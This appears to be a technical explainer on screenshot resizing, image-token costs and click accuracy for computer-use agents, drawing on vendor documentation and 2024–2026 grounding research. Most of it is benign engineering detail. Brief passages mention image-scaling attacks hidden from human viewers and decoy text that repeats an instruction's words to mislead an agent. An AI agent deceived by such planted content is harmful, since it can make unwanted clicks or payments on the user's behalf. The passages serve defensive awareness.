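
### The cost of a safer resizing method

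Developers who shrink screenshots themselves can choose the resizing method, and the choice seems to have little effect on how accurately Claude clicks. In internal tests for its 2026 guide, Anthropic found that several common methods, including Pillow's Lanczos, gave identical results on clicking tasks. Lanczos takes a weighted average, as bicubic resizing does, but over a wider window. Anthropic's sample code uses the Pillow version, whose window grows with the shrinking factor. Quiring and colleagues concluded that attacks on this version can't stay hidden from a human viewer, so developers who copy the sample code already have a fairly safe method.

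Anthropic didn't name every method it tested, so the finding may not cover area resizing. The finding is also only about clicks, and a method that keeps buttons clear enough to find could still blur a decimal point. Quiring and colleagues warn that equal averaging can remove detail, so a developer whose agent reads invoices should compare methods on small digits before switching. Speed is unlikely to be a problem. In their measurements, area resizing was slower than nearest-neighbour but took far less time than running even a 2014 image-recognition model.

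## Image limits, detail settings and what they cost, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, the image limits that force developers to shrink screenshots have risen from thumbnail size to full-screen size, so current models can receive much of the small text that earlier ones missed. The rules still differ between companies, and sometimes between models from the same company. A developer who gets them wrong may end up with misplaced clicks or pay several times more than the task requires.

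### From thumbnails to whole screens

When OpenAI first let developers send images to its models, in late 2023, it gave them a detail setting that controls how much of an image's resolution the model receives. At low detail, the model received a copy of at most 512 by 512 pixels, for a flat 85 tokens. OpenAI still charges this way for two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. At high detail, its software shrinks the image to fit a 2,048-pixel square, then shrinks it again if the shorter side still exceeds 768 pixels. It then divides the result into tiles of up to 512 by 512 pixels and charges 170 tokens per tile, plus the 85.

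Under this rule, a full HD screenshot (1920 by 1080 pixels) is scaled down to 1365 by 768 and split into six tiles, so it uses 6 × 170 + 85 = 1,105 tokens. A 4K screenshot has four times as many pixels but is scaled down to the same size and uses the same number of tokens. Some developers didn't expect this. In *Token Usage for Images Remains Constant Regardless of Size*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user explains that a 3000 by 3000 pixel image reaches the model as 768 by 768, even at high detail.

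Anthropic's early limits were similar. In 2024, its largest listed size for a phone-shaped image was 819 by 1456 pixels, which took about 1,600 tokens. A thousand such images cost about $4.80 with Claude 3 Sonnet. In 2025, Anthropic told developers to estimate an image's tokens by dividing its number of pixels by 750.

Both companies had raised their limits well above this by the middle of 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 accepts images up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side, up from 1,568 in earlier Claude models. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI added an "original" setting that accepts up to 10.24 million pixels, more than a 4K screen has. GPT-6 Astra goes further and keeps any ordinary screenshot at full size. The API (the interface through which programs use the model) still has a limit, but it rejects images above it rather than shrinking them. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example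 of a 6000 by 6000 pixel image, which GPT-5.6 rejects at original detail but shrinks and accepts at high detail.

### Tokens and prices for one screenshot

Anthropic now publishes an exact formula. Claude's visual tokens are patches of 28 by 28 pixels:

tokens = ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, because a partly filled patch counts as a whole one. Anthropic's *Vision* sorts the models into two resolution tiers. The high-resolution tier, for Claude 4.7 and later models, allows up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side and 4,784 tokens. The standard tier, for all other models, allows up to 1,568 pixels on that side and 1,568 tokens.

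A full HD screenshot takes 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens. This is within the limits of the high-resolution tier, so the model receives the screenshot unchanged. On the standard tier, the screenshot has to be shrunk to 1456 by 819 pixels, which takes 52 × 30 = 1,560 tokens. A size of 1568 by 882 would meet the tier's 1,568-pixel limit for the longer side, but it would take 1,792 tokens, which is too many.

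The token limit can also force an image to shrink when both of its sides are within the length limit. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* describes an A4 page scanned at 1075 by 1520 pixels. It would take 2,145 tokens, so a standard-tier model receives it at 924 by 1307, which makes any small print on the page 14% smaller.

OpenAI's current models use patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and OpenAI multiplies the number of patches by 1.2 to get the tokens it bills:

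tokens = ⌈1.2 × ⌈width / 32⌉ × ⌈height / 32⌉⌉

At original detail on GPT-6 Astra, a full HD screenshot takes 60 × 34 = 2,040 patches, or 2,448 tokens. At low detail it shrinks to 512 by 288 pixels, which takes 144 patches, or 173 tokens.

The table adds prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* and from OpenAI. They are the standard rates of autumn 2026 for input, without discounts.

| Model and setting | Size the model receives | Tokens | Price per million tokens | Cost of 1,000 full HD screenshots |
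|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (standard tier) | 1456 × 819 | 1,560 | $1 | $1.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (high-resolution tier) | 1920 × 1080 | 2,691 | $4 | $10.76 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high-resolution tier) | 1920 × 1080 | 2,691 | $8 | $21.53 |
| GPT-6 Astra, original detail | 1920 × 1080 | 2,448 | $10 | $24.48 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 512 × 288 | 173 | $10 | $1.73 |

Token counts alone are a poor basis for comparing companies. GPT-6 Astra uses 9% fewer tokens for the screenshot than Claude Opus 5.5 but costs more than twice as much. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, 2026, and costs $8 per million input tokens according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. If it counts patches the same way as GPT-6 Astra, a thousand screenshots at original detail would cost $19.58.

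### One setting, several meanings

The same OpenAI detail setting can have different effects on different models. On GPT-6 Astra, low detail limits an image to 512 by 512 pixels. On GPT-5.4, low detail allows up to 2,048 pixels on the longer side and 6,144 patches, while high detail allows at most 2,500 patches, so a large square image can cost more at low detail than at high. On GPT-5.2, low and high have the same limits.

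The default has changed too. If a developer doesn't choose a setting, OpenAI uses "auto", which means high detail on GPT-5.4 but original detail on GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With this default, a 4K screenshot uses 2,765 tokens on GPT-5.4 and 9,792 on GPT-5.5. A developer who changes only the model name would get a much sharper picture and pay for three and a half times as many tokens.

OpenAI's *Computer use* recommends original detail for agents and advises against low and high. With a full HD screenshot, choosing high instead of original makes no difference on GPT-6 Astra, because the image needs only 2,040 patches. At high detail, a 4K screenshot would shrink to about 2,100 pixels wide, and the positions in the model's answer would refer to the smaller image. If original detail costs too much, OpenAI suggests that developers shrink the screenshot themselves, and reports strong results at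 1440 by 900 and 1600 by 900 pixels.

### From the model's click to the real screen

When a developer's program shrinks a screenshot, it has to scale the coordinates in the model's answer back up by the same factor. Suppose the bookkeeper's screen is full HD (1920 by 1080 pixels) and the model receives it at 1456 by 819. The scale factor is 1920 / 1456, or about 1.319. The model finds the "Pay" button at (1092, 546), or 1,092 pixels from the left edge and 546 from the top. The program multiplies both numbers by the factor and clicks at (1440, 720), where the button is on the actual screen.

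If the program doesn't apply the factor, it clicks at (1092, 546) on the real screen, 348 pixels too far left and 174 pixels too high. The error is 24% of the target's distance from the top left corner. For a menu at (100, 50), that is 24 pixels across and 12 down, so the click may still land on the menu. A developer who tests the program on menus in that corner might not notice the error until the agent tries to press a button at the bottom of a form.

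A smaller mistake is to assume the model saw 1568 by 882 pixels, which gives a factor of 1.224 and puts the click about 103 pixels too far left. Claude also pads the right and bottom edges to complete the last patches, so an 819-pixel-high picture becomes 840 pixels high, but the padding doesn't count when converting positions. On Apple computers with high-density displays, a screenshot often has twice as many pixels in each direction as the coordinate system for clicks, so the program also has to divide by two.

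In earlier versions of Anthropic's tool, the developer declared the display's width and height, and Claude gave positions on that scale. If a screenshot was over the limit, the API shrank it without warning, so Claude worked from a smaller, blurrier picture than the program assumed. In its May 2026 guide, Anthropic calls this mismatch the primary cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions and says that shrinking screenshots beforehand helps more than almost any other change. The guide gives no figures for how many clicks missed.

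The August 2026 version of the tool no longer accepts a declared display size. Coordinates always refer to the screenshot that the program sent. The API rejects oversized screenshots, so the program has to shrink them itself and therefore knows the scaling factor. Anthropic explains its reasons most clearly in its documentation of a similar option for other images, where it warns that a new image source or a switch to a model on another tier can silently bring resizing back. If the API rejects the image instead, the developer learns of the problem at once. Outside the computer and browser tools, the API still shrinks oversized images silently unless developers ask for an error.

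Anthropic's sample code for the new tool applies the older limits of 1,568 pixels and 1.15 million pixels in total, whichever model the developer uses. It would shrink a full HD screenshot to 1429 by 804 even for Claude Opus 5.5, which could take it at full size. Clicks would still land correctly because the code also converts their positions, but the model would lose usable detail, including on small buttons and fine print. Anthropic's May guide recommends full HD as the starting point for Opus 4.7 and reports a meaningful gain in quality over 1280 by 720.

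### Savings from low detail

A screenshot sent to GPT-6 Astra costs 93% less at the low detail setting. Pola's *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs* reports a 2026 test of this setting by OpenRouter, a company that sells access to other companies' models. Three models from OpenAI and two from Google each answered 1,730 multiple-choice questions about images, once at low detail and once at auto.

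| Model | Accuracy, low | Accuracy, auto | Cost per question, low | Cost per question, auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.2% | 79.0% | 5.1¢ | 4.5¢ |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.1% | 55.8% | 0.08¢ | 0.14¢ |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.1% | 57.5% | 0.43¢ | 0.66¢ |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 80.1% | 2.96¢ | 2.80¢ |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.5% | 78.4% | 9.53¢ | 11.12¢ |

Every model was less accurate at low detail. The drop was large for OpenAI's models, but the drop for Gemini 3.5 Flash was small enough that chance could explain it, because Pola ran each setting only once. Google's low setting also keeps more of the picture than OpenAI's, so Google's models lost less information.

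GPT-5.5 cost more at low detail than at auto because it reasoned for longer. It produced an average of 1,180 reasoning tokens (the working text a model writes for itself before answering) at low detail, compared with 730 at auto. Output tokens cost more than input tokens, so the extra reasoning outweighed the saving on the image. In one question, the model had to choose between four nearly identical engineering drawings. At low detail the fine lines blurred together, and it reasoned for longer but still chose the wrong one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1 were cheaper at low detail, because Gemini reasoned slightly less and the other two didn't reason at all in this test.

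The result for GPT-5.4 mini is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's documentation. Pola describes low detail on OpenAI's models as a 512-pixel version of the image. OpenAI's guide lists the much higher limits described above for GPT-5.4 mini, under which most of the test images would have been the same size at both settings. Switching to low detail should then have had little effect, but the cost fell by about 40% and the accuracy by almost 10 points. OpenAI may have changed the setting after the test, or the guide may be wrong. Developers who use this model can check the token count on their bill.

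OpenRouter earns money when developers use models, so it isn't neutral about how much they should send, but its main advice would lower their bills. Pola recommends keeping the image sharp and limiting reasoning instead. Setting reasoning to low cut GPT-5.5's cost at low detail from 5.1¢ to 1.7¢ per question and lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points. With the same change, Gemini 3.1 Pro at auto detail cost 76% less and scored 1.5 points higher.

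A bigger limitation is that the models answered questions and never clicked. Low detail would probably hurt an agent more. Shrinking a full HD screen to 512 by 288 pixels makes each image pixel cover almost four screen pixels in each direction, so an error of a few image pixels can miss a button. OpenAI says original detail improves click accuracy, and Anthropic warns that screens smaller than 960 by 540 lose too much detail for small controls. Both companies base this on their own experience and publish no success rates by setting.

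Anthropic's tests of agents do support the advice on reasoning. The company ran its models through complete browser and desktop tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. At medium effort, the Claude 4.6 models came close to their highest success rate with about half the output tokens they used at high effort. With reasoning off, the models made more mistakes and had to retry, so they produced more output in total than at low effort.

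On GPT-6 Astra, low detail saves 2,275 input tokens per screenshot. At $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, that saving disappears if the blurred picture makes the model write 455 extra tokens. GPT-5.5 wrote 450 extra reasoning tokens per question in OpenRouter's test. If an agent misses a button, another attempt adds to the cost.

### The cost of a fifty-step task

In a long task, the cost of one screenshot matters less than the number of times the program sends it. Anthropic points out that a model keeps nothing between requests, so the program resends the whole conversation at every step, including all the earlier screenshots. If each step adds one screenshot, the first request contains one, the second two, and the fiftieth fifty. Counting repeats, the program sends n(n + 1) / 2 screenshots over n steps, or 1,275 for a 50-step task.

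If an agent resends all earlier screenshots at each step, a 50-step task sends 1,275 images. At full HD on Claude Opus 5.5, these cost $13.72, compared with $0.54 if each screenshot were sent only once. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a 100-step task would cost about $54. That length is realistic, since Claude Opus 4.8 took about 103 turns per task in *OSWorld 2.0*.

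Caching removes most of this cost. The provider stores the part of a request it has processed and charges much less for that part when the next request begins in exactly the same way. On Claude Opus 5.5, storing new tokens costs $5 per million instead of the usual $4, but reading them back costs only $0.20. The cache lasts five minutes at this price, which is long enough for an agent that works steadily but may be too short for one that waits for a person's approval.

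Developers can also prune the history by replacing old screenshots with a short note. Anthropic suggests keeping the last three and pruning about 25 at a time. In a 50-step task, pruning happens once, at step 29, and reduces the total number of screenshots sent across all requests from 1,275 to 725. The costs in the table are for screenshots only.

| Method | Claude Opus 5.5, full HD | Claude Haiku 4.5, 1456 × 819 |
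|---|---|---|
| Send everything again at full price | $13.72 | $1.99 |
| Prune, without caching | $7.80 | $1.13 |
| Cache, without pruning | $1.33 | $0.29 |
| Cache and prune | $1.07 | $0.21 |

Caching saves about 90% on Opus 5.5, and pruning as well saves another $0.26. The tool description adds about 4,500 tokens to every request, which costs $0.90 over the whole task without caching.

Pruning screenshots in batches is important because any change to an earlier part of the conversation invalidates the cache from that point on. A program that dropped one old screenshot at every step would invalidate part of its cache each time. On Opus 5.5, sending only the latest three screenshots at full price would cost $1.58, more than keeping all fifty in the cache.

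Pruning saves less money as caching gets cheaper. On older Claude models, reading from the cache costs a tenth of the normal price, and pruning cuts the cached cost by 28%. On Claude Fable 5.2, it costs a fortieth, and pruning would save only 11%. Anthropic also advises against pruning by the developer's program on Fable 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, because removing a screenshot invalidates all the reasoning the model produced after it, and Claude has to continue without that reasoning. According to TrustList, GPT-6.2 Astra also changes how OpenAI preserves reasoning when a program edits the earlier conversation. The table therefore includes the pruned figure for Opus 5.5 mainly for comparison, but developers can still use pruning with Haiku 4.5.

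Some models charge more per token for longer requests. Claude Haiku 5.5 charges $0.10 per million input tokens for requests of up to 100,000 tokens and five times as much for longer ones, and cached tokens count towards the length. With full HD screenshots, an agent would cross that threshold at about step 36. If the program shrinks them to 1456 by 819, all 50 screenshots and the tool description take about 82,500 tokens, which leaves some room for text. Shrinking the screenshots therefore saves much more than the price of the tokens removed, because it can keep requests at the lower rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's input price doubles above 272,000 tokens, and twenty-eight 4K screenshots at original detail would exceed that if the model counts patches as GPT-6 Astra does.

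Pruning can also reduce accuracy. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent reads the supplier's account number at step 5 and pays the invoice at step 40. By then the program has removed the picture of the invoice, and the model has only the number it wrote down. If it misread a digit, it can't find the error without opening the invoice again. Anthropic considers pruning alone acceptable for tasks of up to about 50 actions. For longer tasks it recommends compaction, in which a model summarises the conversation and the summary replaces the history. A misread account number would carry over into the summary. Anthropic's suggested instructions for the summary ask for the user's requests word for word, since an agent that loses them drifts away from the task.

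### Fewer tokens for blank areas

Much of a typical screen is empty background, yet a blank patch costs as much as one full of digits. Researchers have tried to remove such patches before the model processes them. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AQuaUI*, do this without retraining the model. Their program lays large squares over the screenshot and calculates a score for each one:

score = area × variance of the grey levels

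If a square's score is above a threshold, the program splits it into four and repeats the test on each part. A plain margin stays one large square, while a row of buttons becomes many small ones. The program then keeps one visual token from the centre of each final square, along with its original position, and discards the rest. It also compares each screenshot with the previous one, so that an area shown in detail before stays detailed when little has changed.

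Li and colleagues measured how often models clicked the right element in five collections of screenshots. With about 30% fewer visual tokens, average accuracy fell by 0.61 points for the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, 0.48 for the 8-billion and 0.85 for the 32-billion. The older Qwen2-VL-7B lost 3.29 points with 27% fewer tokens. With an earlier method, ShowUI, the same model lost 5.95 points at a similar reduction.

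Losses on difficult screens can be larger than these averages. MAI-UI-8B, a model trained to operate interfaces, lost 1.66 points on average but 5.38 on ScreenSpot-Pro, a collection of screenshots from professional software with many small controls. The method may also discard faint text. Pale grey text on a white page barely changes the grey levels, so the program could treat a payment condition in small grey print as blank and remove it with the background.

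The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL answered only 0.23 seconds faster on average, and the smallest version didn't get faster because choosing the tokens took as much time as it saved. Developers can use the method only with models they run themselves, since it works inside the model's input stage. With Claude or GPT, they can get a similar saving by cropping the screenshot to the relevant window, as long as the program adds the window's position to the coordinates before it clicks.

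## Misplaced clicks and misjudged screens without an attacker, 2024 to 2026

A full-size screenshot is worth its extra tokens only if it helps the agent click in the right place or read the right figure. Since 2024, researchers have tested clicking separately by giving a model one screenshot and one instruction and asking where to click. Higher resolution prevents many misses on small controls. It helps much less when the model confuses a label with the field below it, and not at all when the screenshot is outdated.

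### How tests score a click

In a grounding test, each screenshot comes with a box around the correct element, which the model doesn't see. A click at (x, y) counts as correct if

left ≤ x ≤ right and top ≤ y ≤ bottom

where the four limits are the edges of the box. A model's score is the share of its clicks that land inside. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAI-UI Technical Report*, also use this rule as a reward when training their models at Alibaba.

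The test scores every miss as zero, however serious it is. In the bookkeeper's payment form, a click on the blank space next to "Pay" requires one more attempt, while a click on "Pay all open invoices" could cost a lot of money.

ScreenSpot, which appeared in 2024, has 1,272 instructions for ordinary phone, desktop and web screens. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiMo-GUI* that it represents professional software poorly. ScreenSpot-Pro followed in 2025 with 1,581 high-resolution tasks in 23 professional applications, including programs for engineering design, video editing and statistics. It is much harder. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *RankGround* that UI-Venus-1.5-8B, an open model, scored 58.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 96.3% on ScreenSpot-V2, a later version of ScreenSpot.

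Scores on ScreenSpot-Pro have risen quickly. The last figure in the table comes from Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), and the others come from Zhou and colleagues.

| System | Year | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.8% |
| Claude's first computer use version | 2024 | 17.1% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 2025 | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 72.7% |
| MAI-UI-32B, with zooming | 2025 | 73.5% |
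| Qwen-UI-Agent, with zooming | 2026 | 81.5% |

Qwen-UI-Agent also scores 97.5% on ScreenSpot-V2, which leaves little room for improvement on ordinary screens.

### Small targets

Fan and colleagues measured the boxes in ScreenSpot-Pro and found a median size of 26 by 24 pixels for icons, about 1/7,000 of the screenshot's area. Elements with text had a median size of 111 by 25 pixels.

Shrinking the screenshot makes small targets harder to recognise and click. Anthropic gives the example of a 16-pixel checkbox on a 4K screen, which is only about 5 pixels wide in a 1280 by 720 screenshot. The checkbox's edge is then less than 3 pixels from its centre, so a click that lands 3 pixels off centre horizontally or vertically will miss. The checkbox fills less than 4% of one of Claude's 28 by 28 pixel patches.

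Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of screenshot size alone in *GlassGround*, a paper mainly about smart glasses that view a phone through a camera. As a comparison, they shrank ordinary phone screenshots and kept the instructions and targets the same. The average accuracy of ten open models fell from 94.8% to 85.4%. On a smaller set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 97.2% to 90.1% and GPT-6 Luna from 95.8% to 86.6%.

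The models then got a second look at an enlarged crop around their first answer. The open models' average recovered to 92.2% and Claude's score to 96.5%, while GPT-6 Luna reached only 90.4%. The crop apparently came from the already small image, so it contained no new detail. If so, enlarging a crop can help even without a sharper original, probably partly because it spreads the same target over more patches.

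In Anthropic's internal tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked more precisely than Claude Opus 4.6, even though Opus 4.6 reasons better. Opus 4.7 then roughly caught up with Sonnet. Anthropic suggests enlarging the page in the browser, because even modestly larger targets make clicks much more reliable, and using keyboard shortcuts for the smallest controls. It also advises developers to put the instruction before the screenshot in each request, so that the instruction can guide how the model processes the image. Anthropic gives no figures for any of this.

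### Zooming in on part of the screen

Zhou and colleagues describe a simple zoom in two steps. The model looks at the whole screenshot and gives a rough position. A program cuts out a window around that point, half as wide and half as high as the screenshot, and enlarges it to the screenshot's original size. The model then answers again, and the program converts the answer:

screen position = window's top left corner + position in the enlarged window / 2

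With this method, MAI-UI-32B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 67.9% to 73.5%. Most of the gain came from icons. In software development tools, for example, its accuracy on icons rose from 40.7% to 57.9%, while its accuracy on text fell from 86.4% to 84.4%.

The second look helps only if the first guess was close enough for the window to include the target. Otherwise, the model can only pick something wrong. The window extends a quarter of the screen's width to each side of the guess and a quarter of its height above and below, so on a 4K screen the guess can be off by almost 960 pixels horizontally and 540 vertically.

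Wu and colleagues' program zooms in up to seven times. It stops sooner if two successive answers are closer together than a sixth of the picture's diagonal, partly because a model that keeps zooming can drift away from a target it has already found. The program also searches once for text and once for icons, and the model then chooses between the two results. This method raised the ScreenSpot-Pro score of OS-Atlas-7B, a 2024 model, from 18.9% to 49.7%.

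Every extra look is another call to the model. Fan and colleagues timed several methods with UI-Venus-1.5-8B.

| Method | Calls to the main model | Time per click | ScreenSpot-Pro | ScreenSpot-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole screenshot, once | 1 | 0.48 s | 58.9% | 96.3% |
| Zoom in two steps | 2 | 1.01 s | 69.0% | 94.2% |
| Several crops (MVP) | 3 | 4.05 s | 70.9% | not tested |
| RankGround | 1 | 0.63 s | 71.0% | 95.4% |

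In RankGround, their own method, a program divides the screenshot into nine overlapping crops, each covering a quarter of the screen, and a small model estimates how likely each crop is to contain the target. The main model sees only the most likely one. The small model takes 0.145 seconds and picks a suitable crop 88.2% of the time. When it picks a wrong one, the main model cannot find the target.

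The main model's accuracy fell when it looked at the best two or three crops and kept its most confident answer, from 71.0% with one crop to 64.0% with two and 56.9% with three. Fan and colleagues explain that the model's confidence in one crop can't be reliably compared with its confidence in another. This may also be why Anthropic found no consistent gain from splitting a screenshot into tiles and sending them separately.

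Both cropping methods lowered accuracy on ScreenSpot-V2, probably because its targets were already large enough and cropping removed useful context. Zooming is therefore better as an option for crowded screens than as a fixed step before every click, especially for an agent that clicks hundreds of times in a task.

Zooming also leaves a large gap in accuracy between text and icons. After the two-step zoom, UI-Venus-1.5-8B hit 82.8% of text elements but only 46.7% of icons. Icons are smaller, but many also look alike and contain no words, and enlarging an icon won't help a model that doesn't know what it means. RankGround's small model failed most often in Origin, a plotting program with many similar chart icons, where it chose the wrong crop for 41.9% of tasks.

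Results on UI-Vision, another test with desktop software, also suggest that target size is only part of the problem. Targets there fill about twice as much of the screenshot as in ScreenSpot-Pro. Zooming left MAI-UI-32B's accuracy on basic instructions almost unchanged, at 58.7% with zooming and 59.1% without. But the effect depends on the model, since the much smaller Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 18.9% to 49.0% on the same test with RankGround.

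### Areas of the screen where models miss

Most grounding tests show each target in only one place, so they don't test whether a model would find it elsewhere. In *SCREENHAYSTACK*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) moved three icons around ten screenshots of 3360 by 1924 pixels. The icons were a red star, a red circle with the text "OK", and a clock with the word "clock" beside it. The researchers divided each screenshot into a grid of 40 by 40 cells and put each icon in every cell, which made 48,000 probes (3 icons × 10 screenshots × 1,600 cells).

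Li and colleagues found areas of the screen with low accuracy, which they call blind zones, in all five models they tested. The zones differ from model to model. Qwen3-VL-32B is less accurate in a band near the middle of the screen, while GTA1-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B are less reliable towards the right. Each icon had the same number of pixels wherever it appeared, so low resolution doesn't explain the blind zones.

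The table shows how large these areas are and how the models did on real ScreenSpot-Pro targets. For the last two columns, Li and colleagues marked the weakest fifth of the cells for each model.

| Model | Cells below 80% accuracy | Accuracy in those cells | ScreenSpot-Pro, outside weakest fifth | ScreenSpot-Pro, inside weakest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.2% | 70.5% | 52.9% | 36.8% |
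| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.6% | 19.5% | 54.7% | 47.6% |
| GTA1-7B | 46.3% | 66.5% | 49.0% | 34.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 62.8% | 64.8% | 40.9% | 30.6% |
| UI-Venus-Ground-7B | 22.0% | 47.4% | 50.7% | 41.9% |

The share of weak cells is misleading for some models. The published figures imply that UI-TARS-1.5-7B found the icon in about 73% of all probes. With 30 probes per cell, most of its cells would fall below 80% even if location made no difference. The effect of location is much clearer for Qwen3-VL-32B, which was right 19% of the time in its weak cells and about 96% of the time in the others.

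On ScreenSpot-Pro, accuracy averaged 11.3 points lower inside the weakest areas than outside them. That could be because harder controls tend to sit in those areas, so Li and colleagues moved the targets while keeping the screenshot's contents and the instruction the same. They shifted the whole screenshot by a fixed distance, and anything pushed off one edge reappeared at the opposite edge.

Moving targets into a weak area lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on average, and by 30.2 points for GTA1-7B, while moving them out of one raised it by 8.1 points. When a slide kept the target in the same kind of area, accuracy changed by only about half a point, so the sliding itself did little harm. These results are good evidence that location causes most of the gap. Repeating the test on UI-Venus-Ground-7B with ten new backgrounds produced nearly the same map.

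Uneven training data is a plausible cause of the errors. Menus and toolbars sit in similar places in most programs, so training examples have many targets in some parts of the screen and few in others. Li and colleagues trained models on artificial examples with deliberate gaps. Qwen3-VL-8B still scored 94.4% when the training data had no targets in certain horizontal positions, and 95.3% when the gap was in vertical positions. When the gap was defined by both horizontal and vertical position, it scored 77.4%, and adding examples in the missing region raised the score to 94.1%. Li and colleagues also checked whether the errors cluster at the boundaries between visual tokens or all point in one direction, but neither explained the pattern.

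The same remedy had a smaller effect with real data. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on about 101,000 ordinary examples raised its ScreenSpot-Pro score from 50.3% to 59.5%. Adding 23,392 examples with randomly shifted targets raised it to 60.4%. Shifting the targets towards the model's weak areas instead raised it to 61.5%, about one point more than random shifting.

All five models are open and have at most 32 billion parameters, so these results don't show whether the commercial Claude or GPT models have similar weak areas. A developer can look for such areas by drawing an agent's clicks on the saved screenshots, which Anthropic recommends for diagnosing failures. If the misses cluster in one part of the screen, moving the window or scrolling the page may prevent them.

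Zooming changes a target's location as well as its size. A crop centred on the first guess puts the target near the middle of the new picture, where Qwen3-VL-32B is weakest. MAI-UI-32B, which builds on Qwen3-VL, still gained from zooming. Either its further training removed the weakness or the larger target made up for it.

### Layout, covered windows and matching words

In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) changed web pages in ways that agents would often meet in ordinary use, then tested three 7-billion-parameter models on the same 390 steps. Setting the browser's zoom to 70% lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points. They conclude that the models partly memorise where things usually are, and they saw models click where the target had been at full size. But 70% zoom also halves the area of every button, which could by itself cause some of the misses.

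Changing the style and order of the buttons had almost no effect on average accuracy but changed many individual answers. In 4,680 comparisons, 378 answers went from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right. An agent that presses the correct button today may miss it after a redesign, even if its benchmark score stays the same.

The largest drops came from instructions that described a target by its position, such as "the button above 'Email'", instead of naming it. UI-TARS-1.5-7B fell from 91.0% to 35.0%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 86.9% to 45.0% and GTA1-7B from 92.8% to 65.8%. When UI-TARS-1.5-7B reasoned in words before answering, its drop shrank from 63.3 points to 48.7. The picture was the same with and without reasoning, so at least some of these errors came from how the model used the picture rather than from a lack of detail in it.

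Wang and colleagues also report that models tend to click on text that matches the instruction, even when it is the wrong target. For example, a model that has to fill in a first name may click the label "First Name" instead of the empty box below it. Wu and colleagues observed a similar tendency and attribute it to models being better at language than at recognising icons. Neither group reports how often it happens.

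The harm from clicking a label instead of its field depends on the page. On many web forms, clicking the label selects the field, so the mistake has no effect. On others, the agent's next keystrokes are lost or go into whichever field was active before. The tendency also makes it easier for an attacker to mislead the agent with a decoy that repeats the words of the instruction.

It isn't clear how well further training can correct such errors. Wang and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on altered pages using a method that adjusts only a tiny fraction of the model. Its accuracy fell slightly, and fell further with more examples. Li and colleagues used a similar method on Qwen3-VL-8B, and its score on ScreenSpot-Pro rose about nine points before they added any shifted targets. UI-TARS may have had less room to improve because it had already been trained heavily on interfaces, but the two studies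 also used different training data.

On a desktop, one window often covers part of another. In *WinDeskGround*, Zhao, Chen and Wang (2026) built artificial Windows desktops from 585 screenshots of real windows. They varied the number of windows, the visible share of the target, and the similarity of other controls, for example by placing a second "Login" button near the right one. When they changed one factor at a time, covering the target hurt accuracy more than clutter or similar controls did. The other factors mattered more in combination. They kept at least 30% of the target visible, because people's answers also became inconsistent below that level.

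A sharper screenshot can't show what is behind another window, so the agent has to bring the right window to the front first. Anthropic also notes that the operating system draws some drop-down menus outside the part of the browser that the screenshot captures. The model then seems to fail at a simple menu because it can't see it, and the developer has to let it use the keyboard or the page structure instead.

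### Outdated screens, batches and unchecked success

Grounding tests use still images, so they can't measure what happens when the screen changes after the screenshot. The drifting pop-up in *OSWorld 2.0* is an extreme case. More often, an advertisement loads late and pushes a form down, or a notification appears over a button. A program can reduce the risk by waiting for the page to settle before it takes the screenshot, although some pages never stop changing.

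Batches increase this risk. More than 40% of Qwen-UI-Agent's outputs in computer tasks contain one, according to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*. The chance of at least one misplaced click also grows with the number of clicks in a batch. If each click independently hits its target with probability p, all k clicks in a batch hit their targets with probability pᵏ. At 97.5% per click, the score on ScreenSpot-V2, a batch of four clicks would succeed about 90% of the time.

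Suppose the bookkeeper's agent has just typed the supplier's account number. It sends a batch that clicks the amount field, types 1480.00 and clicks "Pay". If the first click misses and the cursor stays where it was, the program adds the amount to the end of the account number and submits the form. Nothing stops the batch, because a click in the wrong place still counts as a completed click.

Anthropic recommends batching actions that don't depend on each other's visible results, such as filling in several fields. It advises against batching when the agent is exploring an unfamiliar page or recovering from an error. For the payment form, a sensible compromise would be to fill in the fields as one batch and take a new screenshot before clicking "Pay".

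A new screenshot helps only if the model checks it, which Claude, for example, doesn't always do. Zhou and colleagues trained a small phone model to check its own progress every few steps for failed actions, wrong input and repeated actions that achieve nothing. If it finds a problem and the screen shows no sensitive data, it hands the task to a larger model in the cloud, with a short description of the problem. This improved the phone model's results by 33%, although some of the gain came from the larger model.

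Judging success from screenshots is also error-prone. To identify successful training attempts, Zhou and colleagues used fixed rules for simple tasks and had a model judge recordings of complex ones. The combined verdicts agreed with human annotators 83% of the time. An agent that judges its own work from the last screenshot may well make similar mistakes. After a payment, it would do better to check the bank's list of transactions, because a message such as "Form submitted" confirms only that the site received the form.

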